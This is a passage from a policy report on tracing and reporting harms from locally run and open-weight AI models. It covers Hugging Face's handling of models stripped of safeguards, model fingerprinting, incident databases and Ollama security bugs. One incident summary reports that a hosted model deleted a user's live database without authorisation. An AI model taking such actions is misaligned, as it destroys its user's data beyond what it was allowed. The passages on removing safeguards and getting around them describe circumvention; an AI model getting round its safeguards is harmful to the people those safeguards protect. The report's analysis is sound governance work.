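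Organisations that manage many devices can compare records from all of them. *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) proposes a short record for this purpose. It would include the system version, task type, event type and a coded label for whoever received data, but not messages or screenshots. After an update, a security team could see whether an assistant had begun sending data to new recipients and whether users had received a notice about it.

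Chung and Badhe, who work at Google, also include a field for whether an observation arrived, went missing or was never collected. Without it, a silent device could easily be counted as a healthy one. They have only specified the record and haven't collected events from real devices, so nobody knows yet how many problems their design would reveal.

Logs can create risks of their own. Chung and Badhe mention people who share a device with an abusive partner, who might search the assistant's history, and journalists who might be forced to hand over their records. If a company keeps every prompt for a possible investigation, a break-in could also expose more data. Short retention periods reduce these risks, but the record may be gone by the time anyone discovers the harm.

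### What a report button can add

A button next to an answer lets the user decide what to send. For a bad summary, the most useful report would contain the original notifications, the summary, and the versions of the model and operating system, so the maker could try to reproduce the error. In the invented example, if only 5 of the 100 affected users pressed the button, the maker would have five complete cases to study, which would be far more useful than 5,001 noisy answers.

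iPhone users could already report concerns about a summary in December 2024, but Apple did not tell the BBC how many had done so. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the button failed to alert Apple or whether Apple knew about the errors before the BBC complained.

Users can report a mistake with a button only if they notice it. Pandey and colleagues examined 3,019 short answers that the model had given with high confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong. They compared 15 features that a user could see, such as length, cautious wording and stated confidence, and trained a classifier on them to tell right answers from wrong ones. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They did not test human readers, who may know something about the subject, but a reader who doesn't can expect little help from the way an answer looks.

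Errors in summaries should be easier to spot because the user can open the original, but people use summaries to avoid reading everything. Someone who glances at a false headline and puts the phone away won't know there is an error to report.

Many of the people affected also can't use the button, because the error appears on someone else's device. Mangione could not have used it to correct the claim about him, and the BBC could not have used it to report an error on a reader's phone. The BBC had to see a screenshot first and then complain to Apple like anyone else.

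## What Hugging Face can see and remove

The BBC could complain to Apple about a false headline because Apple made the phone, the model and the feature. It is harder to know whom to contact about a dangerous open-weight model. If someone has modified the model, the original developer may have had nothing to do with the changes, and the person who made them may have left only a username. Hugging Face usually made neither version, but it often distributes both and can remove them from its site.

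### From upload to download

Hugging Face stores the files that people upload, so it can examine them directly. A security researcher who scanned the site on 26 November 2026 counted 3,273,389 public models, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

Protect AI, a Hugging Face partner, scans models for malicious code, and users can see the results before downloading, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. The scans help protect the downloader's computer, but they won't catch a model that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, because the bad answer comes from the model's weights rather than from malicious code.

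For much of the rest, Hugging Face depends on what uploaders write. They can add a model card, a page that describes the model and names its licence, training data and parent model, but many leave gaps. Only 7.1% of models declare their training datasets, according to *Don't Trust the Label* (2026).

Hugging Face also counts downloads, but the 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b don't mean 3 million users, or even 3 million copies. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the server counts requests for certain files, by default a small configuration file. A request that only checks the file's details counts as much as one that fetches it. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, yjernite points out that copies programs have already stored locally, VPNs and spam also distort the count.

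Once someone has a model file, Hugging Face can't see whether they run it, what they ask it or how they change it. It can examine a modified version only if someone uploads it.

### One takedown

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic", which mean that somebody has removed the safeguards. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in early October the company took down one of these, a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber".

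The same uploader's other models stayed up, including another version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards. Users must accept conditions to download it, and the uploader claims it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people also advertised models for use in attacks, and the makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. Hugging Face didn't answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not the others.

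The content policy doesn't explain the difference either. It restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems", as well as content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms. A model without safeguards will help with an attack or a crime novel, and its maker may have had neither in mind. The clearest evidence of what a model was designed for is often its description, so an uploader can make a model look more acceptable by deleting a few words from its name, without changing its weights. But that doesn't explain why models openly advertised for attacks stayed up.

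GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, has a narrower rule. It bans content that directly supports unlawful attacks already causing technical harm, and makes allowance for tools that also have a legitimate purpose. That rule is easier to apply to an attack program that investigators find on a victim's computer than to a model, which may leave no trace there.

Hugging Face can disable content or suspend accounts, and users who disagree can complain, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. It also reserves the right to moderate content outside its listed categories if developments in AI create new risks, as ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* notes. So it could remove all 6,500.

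### Complaining in public

Anyone can report a model by opening a menu on its page, choosing a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and writing a description. The report opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. Making reports public fits the approach in Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy*, which encourages uploaders, users and staff to work out solutions together.

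A public discussion works well for reporting a broken file or a disputed licence, but badly for a woman who discovers a model that generates sexual images of her, because complaining would draw attention to the model. Private reports do reach the staff somehow. In *Illegal or restricted content* (no-mad), a staff member tells the owners of an app on the site that it was flagged because of a private report, and that they can get it reinstated by adding safeguards or removing the offending images. That remedy suits an app running on Hugging Face's servers, where the correction reaches everyone who uses it there, but it does much less for a model that people have already downloaded.

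Hugging Face changed its terms of service after eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, raised concerns about compliance. eSafety knew of Australians who had downloaded models from platforms like Hugging Face and used them to make child sexual exploitation material. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission was examining a research report with similar allegations.

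### Should the models stay up?

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that a model without them is simply "an answering machine". He argues that most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities, but also calls the models "a natural magnet for the bad guys".

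Defenders sometimes run into safeguards, as Hugging Face's staff did while investigating the July intrusion. But the staff got their answers from GLM-5.2, so it isn't clear they needed a version without any safeguards.

Another argument for leaving the models up is that a determined criminal could remove the safeguards without help. Woodward replies that this is still quite different from giving everyone the finished model. 何 reports that Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody controls a model after its release. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove safeguards, would like a middle ground where people can customise models without losing every safeguard.

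There is little evidence of how people use uncensored models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend them and classified 25% of these projects as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve malicious or legitimate purposes. This doesn't settle whether Weidmann is right about demand, because the study covers only published projects and fraudsters have little reason to publish theirs.

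The number of models is also a poor measure of danger. About 41% of those in the 10a Labs data have between 3 and 8 billion weights. These are small enough to run on many laptops and much weaker than GLM-5.3. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts, and that a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. If Hugging Face has limited staff for this, it would do better to start with the few most capable models than with every model that has a particular label.

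### Copies of copies

By early March 2026, 10a Labs had found 3,471 original models without safeguards on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed versions of them, or about 2.4 for each original. Its totals are higher than Stokel-Walker's partly because it searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese. Most of the people who compress the models take a new one from someone else's public page, convert it into formats that run on ordinary computers, and publish it under their own accounts. If Hugging Face removes the original, the compressed versions remain, and some people will have copied them to Ollama's model library.

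10a Labs concludes that these models persist regardless of what happens to the original. This is true when pages are removed one at a time, but three accounts had published 52% of the compressed versions, so the supply on Hugging Face itself would be rather easy to disrupt. One of the three accounts, with 936 versions, had disappeared from the site by the time 10a Labs published its study. It is unclear whether Hugging Face or the owner removed it.

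Disruption on one site can also just move the models to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how people re-uploaded models from Civitai, a site for image models, to Hugging Face. An archive site listed the old Civitai pages with links to the new copies.

### Tracing a derivative to its parent

Hugging Face has to know which models descend from a given model before it can remove every copy or warn people about a flaw that the derivatives may share. The easiest way to find out is to read what uploaders declare. Xu, Ye and colleagues did this for 2,142,823 public models in October 2025 (*A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, 2026). They used the field for a parent model, the text of the model cards and telltale endings in model names, and found 1,033,781 links between models.

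A sample of the links was compared with a language model's reading of the same pages. The links scored 94% on a measure that counts both missed and false links, but the program still found a parent for about 31% of the pages that had none. A bigger weakness is that uploaders can leave out the parent or name the wrong one.

A platform also has the files, so it can compare the models themselves. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested several methods on models that others had trained further, compressed, merged, or pruned by deleting some of the weights. Methods that compare the weights directly did badly on pruned models. TrFP, which compares how the models compute, did much better.

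Another approach compares how models internally represent requests they would refuse. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on 76 popular derivatives of seven models, and compressed copies stayed closest to the originals. The method seems poorly suited to models without safeguards, since removing refusals may alter what it measures.

Developers can also plant a fingerprint before release by training the model to give a particular answer to a secret question. If a suspicious model gives that answer, it probably descends from theirs. *FPEdit* (2025), *DNF* (2026) and *KinGuard* (2026) each propose a way to plant a fingerprint and measure how often the planted answer survives.

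| Study | Method | Change to the model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* | TrFP | Further training | Similarity close to 1 |
| Same | PCS | Pruning | Almost no similarity left |
| Same | ICS | Pruning | Similarity below 0.58 |
| *FPEdit* | FPEdit | Compression to 8 or 4 bits | Planted answers survive almost perfectly |
| Same | FPEdit | Merging with a model that has no fingerprint | Fewer survive as that model's share grows |
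| *DNF* | HashChain | Two rounds of further training | 0% survive |
| Same | IF | Two rounds of further training | 100% survive |
| *KinGuard* | KinGuard | Merging with a mathematics model | Nearly 100% survive |
| Same | IF-SFT | Merging with a mathematics model | Quickly erased |

These numbers are somewhat suspect because researchers who propose a fingerprint tend to find that theirs works best. IF also did well in the *DNF* merging test, but a version of it failed the *KinGuard* merging test, so a good result on one model may not carry over to another.

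False matches are also a risk. In the *FPEdit* tests, ordinary questions never triggered the planted answer, but the tests covered only four models. Hugging Face hosts 3.27 million, so a method that wrongly matched one model in a thousand would lead to about 3,300 false accusations against uploaders.

All of these methods require a model to examine, but the victim of the e-mail about bank details has only the e-mail. A watermark in the text might help. The developer would train the model to choose words in a slightly unusual statistical pattern that a program could detect later. But Tse and colleagues point out that users can remove a watermark from an open-weight model by training it further, and that a short e-mail offers little text to test. They think marks in the weights can also be defeated with some effort, but are still useful for making anonymous misuse harder.

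### How use restrictions disappear

Some developers attach conditions to their models, such as a ban on using them for surveillance or malware. Others choose a standard open-source licence such as Apache 2.0, which does not legally allow such conditions, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026).

Even where conditions of use exist, they aren't automatically copied to modified versions of a model. Suppose a developer forbids using a model for surveillance, a second person trains it further on Japanese text, and a third compresses the result. The second and third people each have to repeat the condition on a new page, and nothing happens automatically if they forget.

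Xu and colleagues followed 1,916 models with such conditions to 133,812 descendants, up to ten steps away. On their fitted curve, the share that still showed a restriction halves every 1.31 steps, falling to about 59% after one step, 35% after two and 20% after three. The compressed Japanese model is two steps down, so its page would more likely than not have lost the ban on surveillance.

Xu and colleagues also measured how many models had a licensing position that an outsider could work out from the public record. A model failed if licence information was missing for it or an ancestor, or if it merged parents with conflicting terms that the record couldn't reconcile. Only 38% passed after one step. The share then rose somewhat before falling to 26% at the sixth step and 9% at the seventh. Xu and colleagues call the point where it drops below 20%, here seven steps, the "governance horizon".

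Licence terms hold up better in ordinary software. Xu and colleagues found that the terms of Python software packages weakened over the first two steps and then levelled off. Software packages list their dependencies in a machine-readable form, whereas a derivative model doesn't have to name the parent model whose weights it contains.

The researchers then simulated some repairs. Filling in missing licences from a model's ancestors didn't move the horizon until the rule covered more than half of the gaps, because many families have no ancestor with a usable licence. Requiring a declaration for every model worked better, moving the average horizon to 8.5 steps at 50% enforcement and 19.8 at 75%. Part of this improvement is artificial, because the simulation recorded a model as restricted when none of its ancestors had a usable licence. This gives outsiders a definite answer that may be wrong.

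A restriction may still be legally binding after it disappears from a model's page. Xu and colleagues measured only what was on the public record, on one site in one month. But someone who reports a surveillance tool to Hugging Face will have a weaker case if the model's page no longer mentions any restriction.

### What developers say they watch

Tse and colleagues, who proposed watching public derivatives, also recommend that developers monitor a release's effects through whatever feedback channels exist, even for low-risk models. Z.AI and Concordia AI make these recommendations, but that doesn't show which ones Z.AI follows. Tse and colleagues also cite Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* as evidence that developers admit methods for monitoring open-weight models remain underdeveloped.

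Monitoring public derivatives should at least be easy. Stokel-Walker found public pages advertising versions of GLM-5.3 for cyberattacks, and Z.AI could have found the same pages and reported them to Hugging Face. Z.AI would have learned that the versions existed and roughly how often people requested them, but not what anyone did with them.

Tse and colleagues want platforms to do some of the work that developers can't, including checking who their users are. They also emphasize testing before release. In the United States, this testing will depend mostly on developers, since the government's planned review of powerful models appears to leave out open-weight ones, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*.

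### Could Hugging Face warn people who already have the file?

The scan in November 2026 found five malicious models. In the largest campaign, someone uploaded two supposedly uncensored models with a Windows trojan hidden after the end of the model data. The trojan gives an attacker remote control of the computer. Faisal reports that the five models were downloaded 2,428 times before Hugging Face disabled them, and that one copy was still available through Ollama.

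Most people who downloaded these files would surely want to know. Hugging Face's moderation guide doesn't mention notifying them, and the company's records may not make that easy. Its *Download Analytics* tool for organisations shows how much data each member has downloaded and when they last did so, but not which models. Other server logs may contain more.

For models that require users to accept conditions before downloading, Hugging Face presumably knows which accounts have accepted them and could write to those users. It could extend this to every model by requiring an account and recording each download. But then it would hold a list of everyone who had downloaded an uncensored model, or one for discussing depression, and many people run models locally to stay off such lists. It would be better to let users tick a box to hear about serious problems with a particular model, and to delete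 their addresses when they unsubscribe.

Other warnings need no record of who downloaded what:

- Hugging Face could leave a notice on the page of a withdrawn model, with the reason and the hashes of the affected files. People who came back for an update would see it.
- It could post the same notice on every derivative that declares the model as its parent. Staff already write to uploaders in public discussions, so this would mostly be a matter of automation.
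- Runners could download a list of withdrawn models and compare it with the hashes of the files on the user's disk. The comparison would take place on the user's own computer, so nobody else would learn what was there.

The last of these would reach the most people, because Ollama and LM Studio already go online to check for updates. Compressing a model changes its hash, so the list would miss compressed versions unless someone added each of the 2.4 compressed versions to it. Someone would also have to decide which models belong on the list. A model with a hidden trojan clearly does. But if the list included models merely for lacking safeguards, people who had chosen them for that reason would turn the warnings off and then miss the one about the trojan.

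## What AI incident databases record about local models

Hugging Face can act on a complaint only if told which model is at fault, and the victim of the e-mail about bank details doesn't know. Incident databases start from the harm instead, and some accept a case even when nobody has identified the model. The main example is the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 additions between May and July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618.

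### Who submits and what editors accept

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, even anonymously. But the database credits 902 new incidents to its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, 156 to anonymous contributors combined, and 93 to the next named person. The collection therefore depends heavily on what one person has time to look for.

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five tests for a new incident:

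1. There is a specific event, not just a general risk or trend.
2. The source establishes that AI was involved, even if the exact model is unknown.
3. The harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI.
4. Somebody suffered harm, or something outside the system narrowly prevented it.
5. At least one source supports the essential facts.

The editors record allegations that are already public without investigating whether the source is right, and write "reportedly" or "allegedly" where the facts are uncertain. A software vulnerability or a model flaw that hasn't yet hurt anyone normally counts as an "issue", and other databases specialise in those.

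The e-mail about bank details would probably fail the second test, because the text alone doesn't show that a model wrote it. Suppose, though, that the police arrest someone who admits using a language model but won't name it, and a local newspaper reports this. An editor could then create an entry like this invented one:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Title | Scammers Reportedly Used AI-Generated E-mail to Divert Supplier Payment |
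| Date | The day of the fraud |
| Description | About 500 characters on the event, the role of AI and the harm |
| Alleged developer | Large language model developers |
| Alleged deployer | Scammers |
| Harmed party | Businesses |
| Implicated system | Large language models |
| Editor's note (optional) | Police attribute the e-mail to AI, but nobody has publicly identified the model |

Older entries in the AI Incident Database sometimes used labels such as *Unknown generative AI tools*. Atherton and McGregor now prefer that editors enter a general class, as in the table, or leave the field blank. They also forbid editors to guess the developer from a system's style or popularity. This rule is sensible because editors could otherwise blame OpenAI for frauds that involved an unidentified chatbot.

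No field records where the model ran. An editor can mention it in the description, but an entry about an unidentified model on a laptop will normally look the same as one about an unidentified hosted model. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) argues that a collection of incidents is only as useful for preventing a recurrence as its metadata. If entries recorded where the model ran, readers could tell whether any company could have seen or stopped the misuse.

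### Entries that name a runner or an open-weight model

The AI Incident Database's *LLaMA* page lists four incidents involving Meta's open-weight models. One concerns pirated books in training data and another concerns software packages that models invented, so neither depends on where a model ran. The list also omits the database's *インシデント 578*, even though that entry's title names LLaMA.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1020* names a runner, llama.cpp. The entry is based on *Analyzing llama.cpp Servers for Prompt Leaks* (2025), a study by the security company UpGuard. In March 2025, UpGuard found about 400 exposed llama.cpp servers at any one time, and 117 addresses where strangers could read the prompts. Two of these were in steady use for sexual role-play. In 24 hours, UpGuard collected 952 different messages from the two, covering 108 scenarios, five of which involved fictional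 children. The entry refers to "hundreds of interactive roleplay scenarios", which seems to confuse the scenarios with the messages.

The servers at these addresses answered requests specific to llama.cpp, which is good evidence that they were running it. The evidence that the users controlled the hardware is weaker. UpGuard thought hobbyists owned most llama.cpp servers, because the addresses belonged to many different organisations and weren't concentrated at the big cloud companies. But this describes the servers as a group, and one of the two busy ones could have belonged to a role-play website, whose customers would have been using a hosted model.

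The entry lists "Users of llama.cpp servers" as a developer, as the deployer and as a harmed party. UpGuard had named the three models it found in role-play chatbots, including Midnight-Rose-70B, but the entry names only LLaMA, with Meta as the other developer. A search of the database's tags for a derivative such as Midnight-Rose-70B wouldn't find the case.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 939* concerns "Peer Review", a suspected Chinese tool for monitoring social media. The entry mentions Llama but not the software used to run it. The original source, OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025), reports that somebody asked ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. The model named most often in that code was llama3.1:8b, running through Ollama.

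That is evidence of a plan to use Ollama, either on the operators' own machines or on a rented server. OpenAI couldn't see whether, how or where anyone had run the code, and it couldn't verify what the operators claimed about the tool in their sales pitches. The entry's title still describes the tool as "Used for Real-Time Monitoring", without a "reportedly". OpenAI knew about it only because the tool's makers had used a hosted model for part of the work. If they had also debugged the code with Llama, there would probably be no entry.

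A third entry, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1238*, describes an investigation in which NBC News got around the safeguards of four OpenAI models, including the open-weight oss-20b and oss-120b. The names don't show that the models ran locally, because companies also host open-weight models. The title refers to all four as "ChatGPT Models", so someone reading only the title wouldn't learn that two were open-weight.

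The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* has "Local Testing" in its title but concerns a hosted model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A software engineer reported that the model had deleted his live database while he was testing on his own machine. OpenAI acknowledged reports of unauthorised deletions and said it was adding safeguards, which no company could have promised for the llama.cpp servers.

### The OECD's monitor, AIAAIC and MITRE

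The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is much larger. In early December 2026, it contained about 19,660 incidents and hazards, which software had gathered from the news. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini discards events that seem irrelevant, GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents and hazards, and another model writes the summaries. The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles, and it is still developing a way for the public to submit cases.

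AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works more like the AI Incident Database. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes both as voluntary collections that filter public submissions and publish the results. According to *Why We Need to Know More*, AIAAIC's fields in 2022 included country, sector and operator.

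MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, started an incident-sharing scheme in 2024. It is meant mainly for organisations, which can share anonymised reports with one another without publishing them.

| Collection | Source | Review | Confidentiality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | Public submissions and editors' searches | Human editors | Entries are public, submitters can be anonymous |
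| OECD monitor | News articles | Language models | Entries are public |
| AIAAIC | Public submissions | Its own staff and volunteers | Entries are public |
| MITRE's scheme | Mostly organisations | MITRE | Participants share anonymised reports |

Security schemes like MITRE's may also miss misuse of local models because of how people define a security incident. McGregor argued in a presentation for NIST that misuse of a hosted model is a security incident if the model was supposed to refuse the request. Someone who downloads a model without safeguards has no refusal to get around, so by this logic the same misuse wouldn't count.

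The OECD's monitor records a broad range of events. On one day in December, the hazards it recorded included a speech by the head of MI6 about the risks of AI, and the incidents included an attempted romance scam in Taiwan, although bank staff and the police had stopped the payment. The scam attempt looks more like a hazard by the OECD's own definition.

The internet scan that found 175,000 exposed Ollama machines is in the monitor too. OECD's *Open-Source AI Models Exploited for Criminal Activities Due to Security Flaws* (2026) classifies it as an incident because of "realized harms" such as scams, though it says the article describes no single event. But the scan couldn't show that anyone had used the machines for a scam. Atherton and McGregor would normally treat a study like this as an issue. The OECD's total includes it as one incident, the same as a fraud against one person.

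No published count appears to separate local from hosted models. Atherton groups new incidents by theme, such as scams (27 of the 148) or chatbots and self-harm or violence (11). OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also sorts its data, into 14 themes. The titles in Atherton's list give a rough idea of the imbalance. Between Incidents 1471 and 1592, ten titles name ChatGPT, and none names Llama, Qwen, Ollama or llama.cpp. Some of the unnamed systems could have been local models.

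### How 1,000 harms become 12 entries

An invented example shows how few cases might reach a database. Suppose that local models contribute to 1,000 harms in a year:

1. Somebody notices half of them, which leaves 500. The others include wrong answers that people believe and never check.
2. People recognise 40% of those as involving AI, which leaves 200. They put the other 300 down to ordinary fraud or human error.
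3. Somebody traces 30% of those to a particular model, which leaves 60.
4. Somebody reports 20% of those to a database, which leaves 12.

So only 12 of the 1,000 harms become entries, or 1.2%. The AI Incident Database would also accept many of the 140 cases that dropped out at the third step, since it doesn't require an identified model. If people also reported 20% of those, it would gain 28 entries. A researcher counting incidents by model would still find only 12, because the other 28 would be under general labels such as "Large language models".

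Suppose that hosted models also contribute to 1,000 harms, and that every percentage is the same except the third. People usually know that they were using ChatGPT, so they identify the model in 90% of cases instead of 30%. This produces 36 entries, which would make hosted models appear three times as dangerous even though they contributed to the same number of harms.

Multiplying the 12 entries by 83 doesn't give a reliable estimate of total harms, because nobody knows the real percentages and small errors in them compound. If each of the four percentages could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, 12 entries could represent anything from about 200 harms to about 5,000. Trends in the number of entries are also unreliable, because entries can rise without any additional harm. If people learned to recognise AI in 80% of the cases they noticed, the 12 entries would become 24.

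Even an exact number of harms wouldn't give a rate because, as with the internet scans, nobody knows the total number of uses.

### What the press leaves out

The OECD's monitor depends entirely on news coverage, and the AI Incident Database depends heavily on it. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and English-language reporting to be overrepresented, and harms inside private organisations to be underrepresented. News coverage is especially likely to miss incidents with local models. A hospital that runs a model locally to keep its data private is unlikely to tell a newspaper when the model makes a mistake, and an incident involving ChatGPT is more newsworthy than one involving a little-known compressed version of another model.

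An editor's interests can also affect the number of incidents recorded. Manipulated videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search local news for earlier cases, and at least 15 of the 148 new incidents concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. Still, a determined editor can find many cases the international press has missed, as this search showed. A similar search might find more incidents with local models, but only those where a reporter had identified the model.

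### What other industries learned about reporting

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few schemes work well both for learning from mistakes and for holding somebody responsible for them, because people report less when they expect a penalty.

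Mandatory reporting works best for serious harm and for companies that the authorities can identify. One study cited by Wei and Heim found that when US states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average. Another estimated that legally required reports from manufacturers make up 90% of those in MedWatch, a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database.

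The rules have to be precise, though. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies then failed to report cases where the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

The best-known voluntary scheme is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since the 1970s. NASA runs it, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates the airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it. Such protection seems to matter in medicine too. In one survey, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers couldn't obtain the report for a court case.

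But protection alone isn't enough. NASA also runs a confidential scheme for American railways, modelled on the one for aviation, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation approach would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete fiercely and harms occur in many industries.

*Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) notes that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow. With a local model, such actions require someone who can still correct the copies in use.

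### When the reporter is a private user

None of these schemes was designed for people who run downloaded models at home. Requiring them to report incidents would be pointless, because no authority knows who they are or could check whether they had complied. Immunity won't persuade a fraudster to report a fraud, and it is a weaker incentive for home users than for pilots. A pilot who reports a mistake may be protecting a licence, while most home users have nothing comparable to lose.

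The FDA's experience with MedWatch suggests that relying on volunteers alone is unwise. Patients can report problems to the FDA themselves, but most reports come from manufacturers, who must pass on what they learn. A similar reporting requirement could work for a closed model on a phone, but not for a modified model that someone uploaded anonymously.

The AI Incident Database isn't a good place for private users either, because it normally needs a public source. A user could publish a post about the incident and submit that, but a patient who got dangerous advice about a medicine may not want to. The database does accept previously unreported "variants" of known incidents, but a variant must involve the same AI system as the original incident, and Atherton and McGregor advise against using the category when the system is unknown. This option is therefore least useful to people who can't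 tell which model harmed them.

Pesticide incident reporting may be a better model than aviation incident reporting. Pesticides harm people who are scattered across the country, often far from the manufacturer, and who may not know which product was responsible. Wei and Heim describe a network that collects reports from farm workers, doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and hospitals, so a doctor can report a farm worker's illness even if the worker has never heard of a pesticide database.

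Banks, hospitals, schools and the police could report incidents involving local models. A victim of a fraudulent e-mail about bank details will call the bank anyway, and the bank could pass the case on without waiting for anyone to identify a model. The reporting form would need to accept "unknown" as an answer to most questions about AI and include a separate question about where the model ran.

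When the person who ran the model reports an incident, the report should be confidential but not completely anonymous, so that the recipient can keep the person's name from the public and still ask follow-up questions. The most useful question would be what the model file's hash is. The recipient would have to ask it soon, because a user who has just had a bad experience with a model may well delete it.

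## A security bug in Ollama and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The AI Incident Database normally leaves out software vulnerabilities that haven't hurt anyone. But security researchers have reported such bugs to software makers for decades and have a fairly settled routine for it, which also works for runners, but only if the maker responds and users install the fix.

### From private report to update

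Researchers call the routine coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It gives the maker time to repair a bug before attackers hear about it:

1. A researcher reports the bug privately to the people who maintain the software.
2. The maintainers reproduce the fault and confirm it.
3. They write a fix and release it in a new version.
4. The bug gets a CVE number, such as CVE-2024-37032. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list run by MITRE, which also authorises other organisations to assign numbers.
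5. The researcher or the maintainers publish a notice with the number, the affected versions and the possible consequences.
6. Users install the new version.

The order can vary, and a bug may well get its number before it is fixed. The number lets a newspaper, a scanning company and a hospital's IT department know that they are talking about the same bug. Researchers often set a deadline, commonly 90 days, after which they publish even if there is no fix. Otherwise a maintainer could keep a bug secret forever by not answering.

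### A fix in four hours

*Probllama*, by the security company Wiz, describes a bug its researchers found in Ollama in 2024 after choosing the program to run a model for another project. An attacker who could reach Ollama over a network could overwrite files on the machine and eventually run their own programs on it.

Wiz reported the bug on 5 May 2024. Ollama replied the same day and wrote a fix within about four hours. It released the repaired version, 0.1.34, on 8 May. Wiz published its account on 24 June, which gave users 47 days to update before the details came out.

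On 10 June, Wiz still saw "a large number" of exposed machines running a vulnerable version of Ollama. Its scan had found more than 1,000 exposed machines in all, but Wiz didn't publish how many of these were vulnerable.

The standard Linux installation was fairly safe because it accepted connections only from the same computer. The Docker version accepted connections from anywhere and ran with full administrator rights, so its users were in the most danger. They also had to download the new version themselves.

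### Bleeding Llama

Cyera, another security company, reported a serious bug to Ollama on 2 February 2026. According to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), a stranger who could reach an Ollama machine could copy the contents of the program's working memory, which might include other people's prompts, as well as passwords and keys from the machine's settings. An attacker could have used the bug to find out what people had asked their exposed models, which internet scans couldn't show.

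Cyera asked again on 13 February and got an answer with a proposed fix on 25 February. Cyera approved the fix the same day. Version 0.17.1, which included it, came out on 24 or 25 February, depending on the source. This was slower than in 2024 but still reasonable.

Getting a CVE number took much longer. Ollama asked Cyera to obtain it, and Cyera applied to MITRE on 2 March, sent a reminder on 26 March, and still had no number a month later. Cyera then applied to Echo, a company authorised to assign CVE numbers, and received one within two days. Cyera dates the public entry to 1 May, while MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists 4 May.

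So for about nine weeks, anyone could download the fix, but few people knew that it fixed a security bug. Hartmann (2026) points out in *Three Ollama CVEs in One Week* that the release notes for 0.17.1 didn't mention security. Ollama's code is public, so an attacker who studied the changes might have found the bug, while a hospital would have seen an ordinary update. Cyera had warned Ollama about this on 26 February and suggested posting a security notice on GitHub, which would be faster than going through MITRE.

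Cyera put the number of exposed servers at roughly 300,000, well above the totals from internet scans. It also wrote that Ollama accepts connections from every network by default. Wiz had found that the Docker version does this, but GCVE (2026), another public record of the bug, lists 127.0.0.1 as the default.

It is unclear whether anyone used the bug in an attack. GCVE's record lists exploitation as "none", but such a record can include only attacks that somebody has noticed and reported.

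### Why the routine suits code

Researchers at both companies studied Ollama on their own machines, so they didn't need a victim or any record of how people use the program. Their work didn't depend on seeing the prompts on other people's machines, which nobody can do.

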